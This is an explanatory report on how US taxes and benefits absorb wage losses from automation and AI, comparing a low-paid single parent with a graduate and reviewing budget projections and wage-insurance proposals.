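The results for A and B assume that both claim everything they qualify for. The next table compares them with the average offset for a large group of similar workers, of whom 70 percent receive unemployment insurance, as in East and Simon's corrected figures, 70 percent take up SNAP and 80 percent claim the tax credits:

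| Offset without medical benefits | Everyone claims | Typical claiming |
|---|---|---|
| A, pay cut | 69% | 53% |
| A, no work | 33% | 24% |
| B, pay cut | 30% | 30% |
| B, no work | 38% | 33% |

When people don't claim all the benefits they qualify for, low-skill workers lose more than high-skill workers like B, who gets most of her relief through lower taxes. She doesn't have to apply for those, because her employer withholds less, or nothing.

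Benefit claims can also stay low after an obstacle to claiming is removed. Wu and Meyer found that Medicaid enrolment fell by 4 percent in the first year of Indiana's automated welfare system. Four years after the state scrapped the system, enrolment was still 2 percent lower in the counties that had used it.

Simulations also usually assume that people don't change their behaviour after a wage loss. A husband who works more hours to make up for his wife's lost pay may reduce the family's food aid. A laid-off worker who takes a low-paid job after two months stops drawing unemployment insurance, although much of her loss continues. Both responses lower the measured offset. Other responses can raise it, such as leaving the labour force and qualifying for disability insurance.

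A simulated offset can be lower than a measured one. In the American unemployment simulation by Dolls and colleagues, benefits absorbed 7 percent of the loss, while transfers replaced about 16 percent of lost wages in places exposed to Chinese imports. The regional figure includes Social Security and Medicare, which rose partly because young people moved away. The simulation used the unemployment benefits people reported in surveys, because the surveys don't record the past contributions that determine entitlement. People under-report these benefits, as East and Simon describe, so the simulation probably understates them.

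The two totals are similar, at 34 percent in the simulation and 29 to 37 percent for the import shock with estimated taxes included. The agreement is partly coincidental, because taxes and payroll contributions account for 27 percentage points of the total in the simulation but only 13 to 21 points for the import shock.

### When the loss lasts

An offset calculated for a single year overstates how well workers are protected against a lasting loss. Unemployment insurance, the most important benefit after a layoff, ends after six months in most states. In East and Simon's sample, it had mostly run out within two years, when earnings were still a third lower than before the job loss. They also cite evidence that the typical person who loses a job doesn't have enough savings to cover one month's expenses.

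If A and B stayed out of work for five years and the rules didn't change, their offsets without medical benefits would be:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 33% | 38% |
| Second year | 10% | 20% |
| Average over five years | 15% | 24% |

In the second year A would have about $6,700 in food aid and no other income. B would have no income, and her 20 percent offset rate would consist entirely of taxes she no longer owed.

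A lasting pay cut is easier on A, because food aid and tax credits have no such time limit for a working parent. But her offset depends on having a child at home. In a state with the federal SNAP limit, the same $3,200 loss after the child has grown up is offset by about 20 percent, all from lower taxes.

Norway offers the best evidence on lasting losses by education. Blundell, Graber and Mogstad (2014), in *Labor Income Dynamics and the Insurance from Taxes, Transfers, and the Family*, used tax records for 934,704 men born between 1925 and 1964, covering the years 1967 to 2006. Their low-skill group is narrower than the American one, since it includes only men who had not finished high school. They separated passing changes in income from persistent ones, and estimated how quickly the persistent ones fade:

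**share of a shock remaining after k years = ρᵏ**

If ρ is 1, a loss never fades. The shares in the table apply the estimated values of ρ to a period of ten years:

| Education | ρ before taxes and transfers | Remaining after ten years | ρ after taxes and transfers | Remaining after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not finish high school | 1.00 | 100% | 0.87 | 25% |
| High school | 1.00 | 100% | 0.89 | 31% |
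| Attended college | 0.98 | 82% | 0.94 | 54% |

The Norwegian system also made losses smaller to begin with. For a 55-year-old man who had not finished high school, a typical persistent shock changed annual earnings by 50 percent but changed income after taxes and transfers by 31 percent. College-educated men of that age faced smaller shocks, and taxes and transfers reduced them only a little.

These estimates probably understate the protection for less educated men, because Blundell and colleagues had no data on unemployment benefits or sickness pay and left out years in which a man earned nothing. The after-tax estimate for college-educated men is too imprecise to rule out a loss that never fades. Still, taxes and transfers in Norway help low-skill men more as time passes, whereas A's protection falls from 33 to 10 percent after a year.

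A wife's income made little difference to the Norwegian men after taxes and transfers. American families rely on it more. *Family and Government Insurance* finds that transfers are a major source of protection for Dutch households, while the family plays a much larger part in the United States. Wu and Krueger (2021), in *Consumption Insurance against Wage Risk*, cite an estimate that American couples cut their spending by 3.2 percent when the husband's wage permanently falls by 10 percent, and by 1.9 percent when the wife's does. Their own model gives similar numbers. A is a single parent, so she has no partner's pay to fall back on.

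Governments can also change tax and benefit laws while households are still losing income. In *Fiscal Consolidation and Automatic Stabilization*, Dolls, Fuest and colleagues later added the effect of these changes to that of the automatic response. On this broader measure, the share of income losses that euro area governments absorbed fell from 48 percent in 2008 to 24 percent in 2011. In some of the countries that the crisis hit hardest, the share was negative in some years, so taxes and benefits made households' losses larger.

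## What the offsets imply for the cost of automation

The same fall in wages can cost the government twice as much if it affects one group of workers rather than another. The group affected also determines whether that cost comes mainly from higher spending or lower tax revenue.

### A $100 billion wage loss

Suppose automation removes $100 billion in wages over a year, either all from workers like A, the single parent on $32,000, or all from workers like B, the graduate on $90,000. The table scales up the results for the two households, assuming both start with employer insurance and claim everything they qualify for. It also counts the lost revenue from the employer's half of the payroll tax as a cost to the government.

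| Cost to the public budget, $ billion | A, 10 percent pay cuts | A, a year without work | B, 10 percent pay cuts | B, a year without work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers affected | 31 million | 3.1 million | 11 million | 1.1 million |
| Cash and food benefits | 61 | 25 | 0 | 18 |
| Medical benefits | 0 | 22 | 0 | 8 |
| Lost taxes | 15 | 15 | 37 | 27 |
| **Total** | **76** | **63** | **37** | **54** |

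(Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

At least three-quarters of the cost of A's losses is extra government spending. For B, lost tax revenue accounts for the whole cost of the pay cuts and about half the cost of the lost jobs. A forecast that covered only benefit programmes would therefore leave out the entire cost of cutting graduates' pay.

Far fewer than 31 million American workers are single parents like A, so $76 billion is too high for low-skill workers in general. If all 31 million earned A's wage but had no children, their pay cuts would cost the government only $27 billion, all in lost taxes, which is less than the $37 billion for B. Low-skill pay cuts would cost more than high-skill ones only if single parents like A bore at least a fifth of the low-skill wage loss.

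The minimum-wage studies cover a mix of households and suggest that benefits change by about 30 cents for each dollar change in pay. With both halves of the payroll tax added, $100 billion in pay cuts for low-paid workers would cost the government about $45 billion, plus any income tax they would have paid. This is a better guide than A's $76 billion, though it is much less certain than the two decimal places in the tax tables might suggest.

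For lost jobs, the ranking depends on whether one counts dollars or workers. A dollar of lost wages costs the budget more if A loses her job, but B's job costs more than twice as much as A's because her wage is so much higher:

| Cost per lost job | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| First year, benefits | $15,100 | $23,500 |
| First year, lost taxes | $4,900 | $24,700 |
| **First year, total** | **$20,000** | **$48,200** |
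| Second year, benefits | $7,800 | $0 |
| Second year, lost taxes | $4,900 | $24,700 |
| **Second year, total** | **$12,700** | **$24,700** |

The second-year figures assume that the Medicaid work requirement keeps B off the programme. Benefits shrink as unemployment insurance runs out, but the lost taxes continue for as long as the worker has no job, so they make up a larger share of the government's cost the longer the loss lasts.

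### When pay shifts between skill groups

Automation can also raise one group's pay while lowering another's. A study of immigration offers a way to calculate what such a shift does to revenue. Colas and Sachs (2022), in *The Indirect Fiscal Benefits of Low-Skilled Immigration*, modelled an economy in which workers with and without college experience do different jobs and can only partly replace each other. When a low-skilled immigrant arrives, low-skilled wages fall and high-skilled wages rise. If nobody changes their hours, the two effects cancel out and the total pay of existing residents stays the same. Revenue still changes, because the two groups face different tax rates:

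**change in revenue = pay shifted × (marginal rate of the group that gains − marginal rate of the group that loses)**

The rates are averages weighted by income and include benefits workers lose as their pay rises. Colas and Sachs found that the government gains about $750 a year from this shift for each low-skilled immigrant, nearly 30 percent of the $2,590 in federal income tax the median low-skilled worker pays. Alternative models of the labour market gave gains of up to $1,900.

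The same formula applies to a technology that moves pay from one group to the other. If automation shifted $100 billion in pay from childless low-skill workers to graduates like B, whose rate is 10 percentage points higher, the government would gain $10 billion. If it shifted the same amount from single parents like A, the government would lose $39 billion, because the parents' benefits would rise so steeply. The average across all workers in the immigration study was positive, so a wider wage gap probably raises revenue on balance and a narrower one probably lowers it.

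Automation may change total pay, though. Some of the lost wages can go to the owners of capital, whom this formula doesn't include.

### Which workers AI affects

Earlier automation mostly replaced manual and routine work, while AI mostly affects cognitive work. Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, measured this by having the language model GPT-4o judge 19,200 tasks in 862 occupations. It rated about a third of them as feasible for AI, and a similar number as feasible for robots and conventional software. (GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later models can do much more.)

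Both technologies affect clusters of occupations that need similar skills. A displaced financial analyst is best qualified for other analytical jobs, but AI threatens many of those too. Fan estimates that about 40 percent of a relative fall in demand for an occupation therefore turns into lower relative wages. Workers recover only about 20 percent of their wage losses by changing occupation.

Suppose AI reduces the demand for B's occupation by 10 percent relative to others. Her relative wage would fall by 4 percent, or $3,600, and changing occupation would recover about $720 of that on average. Lower taxes would then offset about $850 of the remaining $2,880, slightly more than changing occupation would.

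Wages would also fall more sharply if automation spread faster, because workers' moves between occupations would at first absorb less of the shift in demand. When Fan modelled the gradual spread of earlier automation, these moves absorbed about two-thirds of the shift. If AI had an equally large effect by 2030, they would at first absorb less than a third.

This work measures differences between occupations, so it doesn't show whether the average worker gains or loses. Althoff and Reichardt (2026) try to answer that question in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, and they are more optimistic. In their model, AI can automate a task, make workers faster at it, or simplify it so that it requires less skill, which lets lower-skill workers compete for jobs they weren't previously skilled enough to do.

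In the middle scenario for AI progress, average wages rise by 28 percent and the *90–10 ratio*, the 90th-percentile wage divided by the 10th-percentile wage, falls by 24 percent. Administrative jobs decline, while construction and manufacturing become more important. Skills associated with law and political science degrees lose value, while those associated with engineering degrees gain value.

Once the model includes the cost of adopting AI, which is highest for lower-skill workers, the 90–10 ratio still falls by 15 percent, but average wages rise by only 0.3 percent. The government would probably collect more tax in the version without this cost, because pay rises so much. When the cost is included, total pay barely grows and more of it goes to people with lower tax rates, so revenue could fall even if nobody loses a job.

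Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, expect larger losses among high-skill workers. Wenger (2026), in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, cites an estimate that AI could displace 10 to 15 percent of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years, with lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals most affected. But many clerical workers also do cognitive work, often without a degree. Dynan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Manning and Aguirre, which found that the workers most exposed to AI tend to be better able to change jobs, but that millions of them, many in clerical or administrative roles, would struggle to do so.

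These projections suggest that AI will affect more well-paid workers than industrial robots did, which would make lost tax revenue a larger part of the cost. They don't establish which skill group will lose more.

### Counting the gains as well as the losses

The $37 billion to $76 billion in the first table is the cost of cushioning workers. It isn't the net effect of automation on the budget, because the money that employers save goes somewhere, and the technology may also increase total output:

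**net budget effect = taxes on income gained elsewhere − cost of the wage loss**

The government taxes capital income more lightly than most wages. Dynan and colleagues put the rate on the extra capital income from AI at 15 percent. They assumed that half of this income would come from new investments, which the government taxes at about 10 percent, and half from existing assets and unusually high profits. For the second half they combined a 21 percent corporate tax with an effective capital gains tax of 9 percent:

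**1 − (1 − 0.21) × (1 − 0.09) = 28 percent**

The average of 10 and 28 percent is 19 percent, which they reduced to 15 to allow for tax evasion. For income that goes to the top fifth of households as a mixture of wages and capital income, they used the Congressional Budget Office's average federal rate of 25.9 percent.

If automation simply moved $100 billion from wages to profits, the government would recover about $15 billion at the 15 percent rate. To break even, it would need much larger gains:

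| For each $100 billion in lost wages | Cost of the wage loss | Gains needed at a 15% tax rate | Gains needed at a 25.9% tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, pay cuts | $76 billion | $508 billion | $294 billion |
| A, lost jobs | $63 billion | $417 billion | $242 billion |
| B, pay cuts | $37 billion | $249 billion | $144 billion |
| B, lost jobs | $54 billion | $357 billion | $207 billion |

These are first-year costs, so the break-even gains for lost jobs would be smaller in later years. The gains could also come as lower prices instead of higher incomes. In *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, Price and Suresh (2026) compare a scenario where a few firms charge monopoly prices for AI with one where AI is available at roughly the cost of running it. Under monopoly pricing, most of the lost wages become taxable profits. When AI is sold near cost, competition lowers prices. Households can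 then buy more with the same money, but that gain isn't subject to income tax, so tax receipts can fall even if the economy produces just as much.

### What the budget scenarios assume

Several groups have projected the net effect of AI on public budgets. Their results differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how governments tax the gains, what displaced workers receive, and whether public spending grows with the economy.

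#### How governments tax the gains

Dynan and colleagues constructed four scenarios covering 30 years. Each adds to the growth of *total factor productivity*, the output that the economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital:

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who receives the extra income | Federal debt after 30 years, relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
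| 1 | 0.5 points | none | everyone, in proportion to income | −39% of GDP |
| 2 | 0.5 points | none | top fifth | −49% of GDP |
| 3 | 0.5 points | 2% | top fifth | −49% of GDP |
| 4 | 1 point | 6% | capital owners in the top fifth | −49% of GDP |

In the Congressional Budget Office's baseline, federal debt rises from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 30 years, so even the better results leave it higher than today. Moving the gains to the top fifth reduces debt by another 10 percentage points because richer households pay higher average tax rates. The immigration study found a similar effect for shifts between skill groups.

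The fourth scenario has twice as much extra productivity growth as the second but no larger improvement in debt, because taxing capital income at 15 percent instead of 25.9 percent offsets the entire benefit of the faster growth. If workers in the top fifth shared in the gains, debt would be 94 points lower than in the baseline.

The Yale Budget Lab found a similar effect over a shorter period. In a July paper, Iselin and Nunn projected that rapid AI growth would raise federal revenue by up to $216 billion in 2030, or 3.3 percent, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). The gain would be about twice as large if labour and capital kept their present shares of income. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) puts the projected deficit that year at $2.2 trillion, about ten times the $216 billion. In Iselin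 and Nunn's slow-growth scenario, revenue hardly changes.

Price and Suresh are more pessimistic because they begin with lost jobs. They simulate AI replacing either 10 percent of workers or all of them, and vary whether displaced workers find new jobs and how firms price AI. Losing highly paid jobs reduces revenue the most, and extra corporate tax doesn't offset the loss. Even if displaced workers find new jobs with similar pay, the effect on the budget is comparable to that of a recession.

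#### What displaced workers cost

Dynan and colleagues left extra means-tested benefits for displaced workers out of their third scenario, and say that a more precise estimate would include them. The per-job costs above give a rough idea of the amount left out. In the scenario, about 3 million people are out of work at any time because of AI. Other workers make up for their lost output, so total labour income doesn't fall and only the benefits need to be added to the estimate.

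If all 3 million were in their first year without work, they would receive $45 billion a year at A's rate or $70 billion at B's. With US GDP at about $31 trillion, that is 0.15 to 0.23 percent of GDP. Over 30 years it would add at most about 7 percentage points of GDP to debt, before interest, compared with the 49-point improvement. The real figure would probably be lower, because many people would be out of work for more than a year and their benefits would shrink.

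The fourth scenario also omits the tax lost when capital replaces displaced workers' wages. About 10 million people would be permanently out of work. At the second-year rates, they would cost the government $127 billion a year if they were all like A and $247 billion if they were all like B. Taxing the capital income that replaced their wages at 15 percent would recover $48 billion in the first case and $135 billion in the second, leaving a net cost of about $80 billion to $110 billion a year, or about 0.3 percent of GDP.

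This automatic cost is surprisingly small for such a severe shock, mainly because current law does little for people who stay out of work for years, so most of the loss falls on them. Congress seems unlikely to leave 10 million people in that position, and any new help would add to the cost.

*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) does include more people on income support. It estimates that a once-in-a-generation productivity boom could cut the annual deficit from about 6 to 2 percent of GDP by 2036, but that five side effects of AI could reverse more than half of that improvement. These are weaker employment, lighter taxes on capital, higher interest rates, more defence spending, and the added pension and Medicare costs of longer lives.

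*AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say* (Bove, 2026) reports that in the most disruptive scenarios, about 6 million fewer people work by 2036, and higher interest rates add around $60 billion to the cost of federal debt. At the second-year rates, 6 million displaced workers would cost $76 billion if they were like A and $148 billion if they were like B. Either amount is well below half of the $2.2 trillion gain, so cushioning workers can account for only a modest part of the total loss. Harris and colleagues find that the GDP growth rate matters far more than any other assumption.

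*Even an AI-Sparked Economic Miracle Will Not Save the Federal Budget* (Riedl 2026) gives displacement a larger role. An extra percentage point of productivity growth each year would raise revenue by $834 billion in 2036, and Riedl counts about $1 trillion in total gains. Aid to displaced workers and the loss of their tax payments would use up 15 to 40 percent of the new revenue, and Riedl assumes 25 percent, or $250 billion a year. After higher interest costs and some savings on debt, the deficit would be about $600 billion lower than the $4.4 trillion projected under current policies.

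The $250 billion seems high for the automatic response alone. In one of Riedl's scenarios, 2 to 3 million people, many of them mid-career professionals, are out of work at a time. In the other, 4 to 5 million young people find only lower-paid work or none. Three million workers like B would cost $145 billion in their first year, or about $180 billion after adding a quarter for inflation by 2036. This estimate supports the lower part of Riedl's range. Reaching the upper part would require more displacement, costly retraining or more generous benefits.

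*AI could solve America's $39 trillion debt crisis* (Angelo 2026) describes an earlier Yale Budget Lab analysis, published in May, that compared two levels of government support for displaced workers, assuming annual productivity growth of 2.5 percent. The lower level was $5,500 a person, what the government now spends on each unemployed worker, and the higher was $42,400, what it spends on each retiree. In both cases, debt grew more slowly than it would without AI but did not stay at its present share of GDP.

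For 10 million people, the two levels would cost $55 billion and $424 billion a year, so the choice between them matters more than whether the displaced workers resemble A or B.

#### Whether public spending keeps up with growth

Most of the improvement in debt in the American scenarios comes from spending that grows more slowly than the economy. In the first scenario by Dynan and colleagues, slower spending growth accounts for 30 points of the 39-point improvement, and higher revenue as a share of GDP accounts for only 2. For example, existing retirees' Social Security benefits rise with prices, so they fall behind wages if AI raises wages. In the past, Congress has kept most other spending roughly stable relative to GDP. If it does so again, much of the improvement would disappear.

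Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, found that the same assumption determines whether deficits rise or fall in the European Union. Their model includes a private sector and tax-funded public services, such as schools and hospitals. If consumption taxes are left aside, the change in the deficit as a share of the economy is:

**(labour tax rate − capital tax rate) × fall in labour's share of income + change in public services' share of the economy**

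In the main scenario, capital takes over another 5 percent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 percent in public services. Output grows by 12 percent. If public services grow as much as people want them to, the deficit rises by nearly 1 percent of the economy, almost entirely because income moves from labour to capital. If governments hold public services fixed, the deficit falls by 1.5 percent.

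Public services could grow by 7.3 percent without increasing the deficit, compared with the 11.3 percent people would want. The increase in the deficit also varies with the gap between labour and capital taxes, and would be over three times as large in Slovakia or Greece as in Luxembourg or the Netherlands.

Bastani and colleagues do not model unemployment, and they assume that cash transfers grow with GDP. The deficit in their model would be larger if governments had to pay more to displaced workers. It could be smaller if benefits rose only with prices or wages, as they do under many existing rules, but then recipients would fall behind the rest of the population.

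The table compares the main assumptions and results:

| Source | Growth | Lost work | Extra benefits for displaced workers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynan and colleagues | 0.5 to 1 point more productivity growth a year | 0 to 6% of workers | left out | debt 39 to 49 points of GDP below baseline |
| TaxProf Blog, on Yale's July paper | rapid AI growth | lower labour share of income | revenue only | up to $216 billion more revenue in 2030 |
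| Price and Suresh | varies with AI prices and re-employment | 10% or all workers | revenue only | higher profits don't replace lost labour taxes |
| Harris and colleagues | once-in-a-generation boom | up to about 6 million workers | included | more than half of the deficit reduction could be lost |
| Riedl | 1 point more productivity growth a year | 2 to 5 million workers affected | included as a share of new revenue | deficit about $600 billion lower in 2036 |
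| Bastani and colleagues | output up 12% | no unemployment | left out | EU deficit up nearly 1% of the economy |

### Will the tax base hold?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington research group that wants faster adoption of AI, considers these worries overstated. ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* (2026) calculates how far labour's share of income would have to fall before tax revenue shrank. It starts with a share of 57 percent and revenue of $4.7 trillion. With normal economic growth, the share would have to drop to about 52 percent in a single year for revenue to fall below $4.7 trillion. For revenue to stay at that level for ten years, the share would have to fall to 21 percent.

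Labour's share of income mostly stayed between 57 and 64 percent from the 1950s to 2023, even as computers and the internet spread. ITIF expects displaced workers to move into new jobs again, and warns that higher taxes on capital would discourage investment in AI and research.

The calculation shows that total revenue is unlikely to collapse, but revenue could stay above $4.7 trillion and still fall far behind what the government needs to pay for existing pensions and health care. The growth rate appears to include inflation, and the government's costs also rise over ten years. By ITIF's own method, a 5-point fall in labour's share would cost the government about $260 billion a year at present GDP, even if economic growth kept total revenue from falling.

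The method overstates the lost revenue in one respect, because it subtracts the tax on lost wages, at an average rate of 17 percent, without adding any tax on the profits that replace them. If the government taxed those profits at 15 percent, it would lose 2 cents for each dollar that moved from wages to profits. But workers like B pay much more than 17 percent on their last dollar of wages. If their pay fell by 10 percent and profits rose by the same dollar amount, the government would lose 22 cents of each dollar shifted. A national average therefore understates the risk to revenue if AI mainly replaces well-paid work.

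The historical evidence is also less reassuring for displaced workers than for the economy as a whole. Dynan and colleagues cite research by Feigenbaum and Gross, which found that telephone operators replaced by mechanical switches tended to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work ten years later. New jobs can maintain labour's share of income without going to the people who lost the old ones.

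Others think that even profits may be hard to tax. Brookings' *Future tax policy* describes a hypothetical future in which AI systems run companies and reinvest most of the surplus in data centres and power plants, leaving little taxable profit. Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, make the less speculative point that most rich countries tax labour much more heavily than capital, so governments shouldn't assume that growth from AI will bring in revenue at the usual rate.

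The Tax Foundation and ITEP disagree less about what to do now than they appear to. The Tax Foundation argues against designing tax policy around extreme scenarios but supports reforms that would make sense whether or not those scenarios occur. ITEP's *What Federal Tax Policy Can Do About AI* (2026) does not endorse a single AI tax either, though its options include higher taxes on wealthy investors and large corporations. A higher capital tax would recover more of the gains from automation, but those gains would be smaller if the tax also discouraged investment.

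### Automatic responses and new programmes

All the costs for A and B come from existing law. Congress could also create new programmes for displaced workers, which would reduce their losses but increase the cost to the budget.

*Wage insurance* is one of the most common proposals. It pays workers who lose a job and then take one with lower pay:

**payment = half of (old wage − new wage), up to a limit**

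Brookings' *Wage insurance* (2016) gives the example of a worker who earned $800 a week and finds a new job at $400. Wage insurance capped at $200 a week would raise her income to $600. Unemployment insurance would stop once she took the new job.

Suppose B loses her job and finds one that pays $60,000, which is $30,000 less. Lower income and payroll taxes offset $8,245 of the loss, or 27 percent. Wage insurance with the same limit would add $10,400 a year and raise the offset to 62 percent, before any tax on the payment. For $100 billion of such losses, wage insurance would double the cost to the budget from about $35 billion to $70 billion, including the lost employer payroll tax.

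A would gain less from wage insurance. If she moved to a job that paid $24,000, it would pay her $4,000 a year, but her food aid would fall by about $1,800 if SNAP counted the payment as unearned income. Savings on existing programmes therefore offset part of a new programme's cost, and most of those savings come from low-skill households.

The United States has tried wage insurance on a small scale. Trade Adjustment Assistance paid workers aged 50 and over half of their lost wages for up to two years after they took a new job. Its authorization has lapsed, and workers who lost their jobs after June 2022 are not eligible. Dynan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hyman, Kovak and Leive that found that eligibility for these payments substantially increased employment and earnings in the short run. If that held for workers displaced by AI, the extra taxes they paid and the benefits they no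 longer needed would recover part of the cost of the insurance.

A programme limited to AI would be hard to run, because officials would have to decide whether AI caused each layoff. Opening it to all laid-off workers would avoid that problem but cost more. Unemployment insurance already covers layoffs whatever their cause, and Congress could extend it beyond 26 weeks for people who need time to retrain. But people search less urgently for work when their benefits last longer.

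Third Way's *AI disruption plan* proposes wage insurance for older workers and a national minimum for unemployment benefits. It would also extend benefits automatically when layoffs rise. Congress would have to pass a law to create this trigger, but later spending increases would be automatic, like the responses in the tables for A and B.

A universal payment would cost far more because most of it would go to people who had lost nothing. Riedl estimates that even $3,000 a year for everyone would use up all the new tax revenue from an AI productivity boom. One adult's payment would replace 9 percent of A's former wage or 3 percent of B's.
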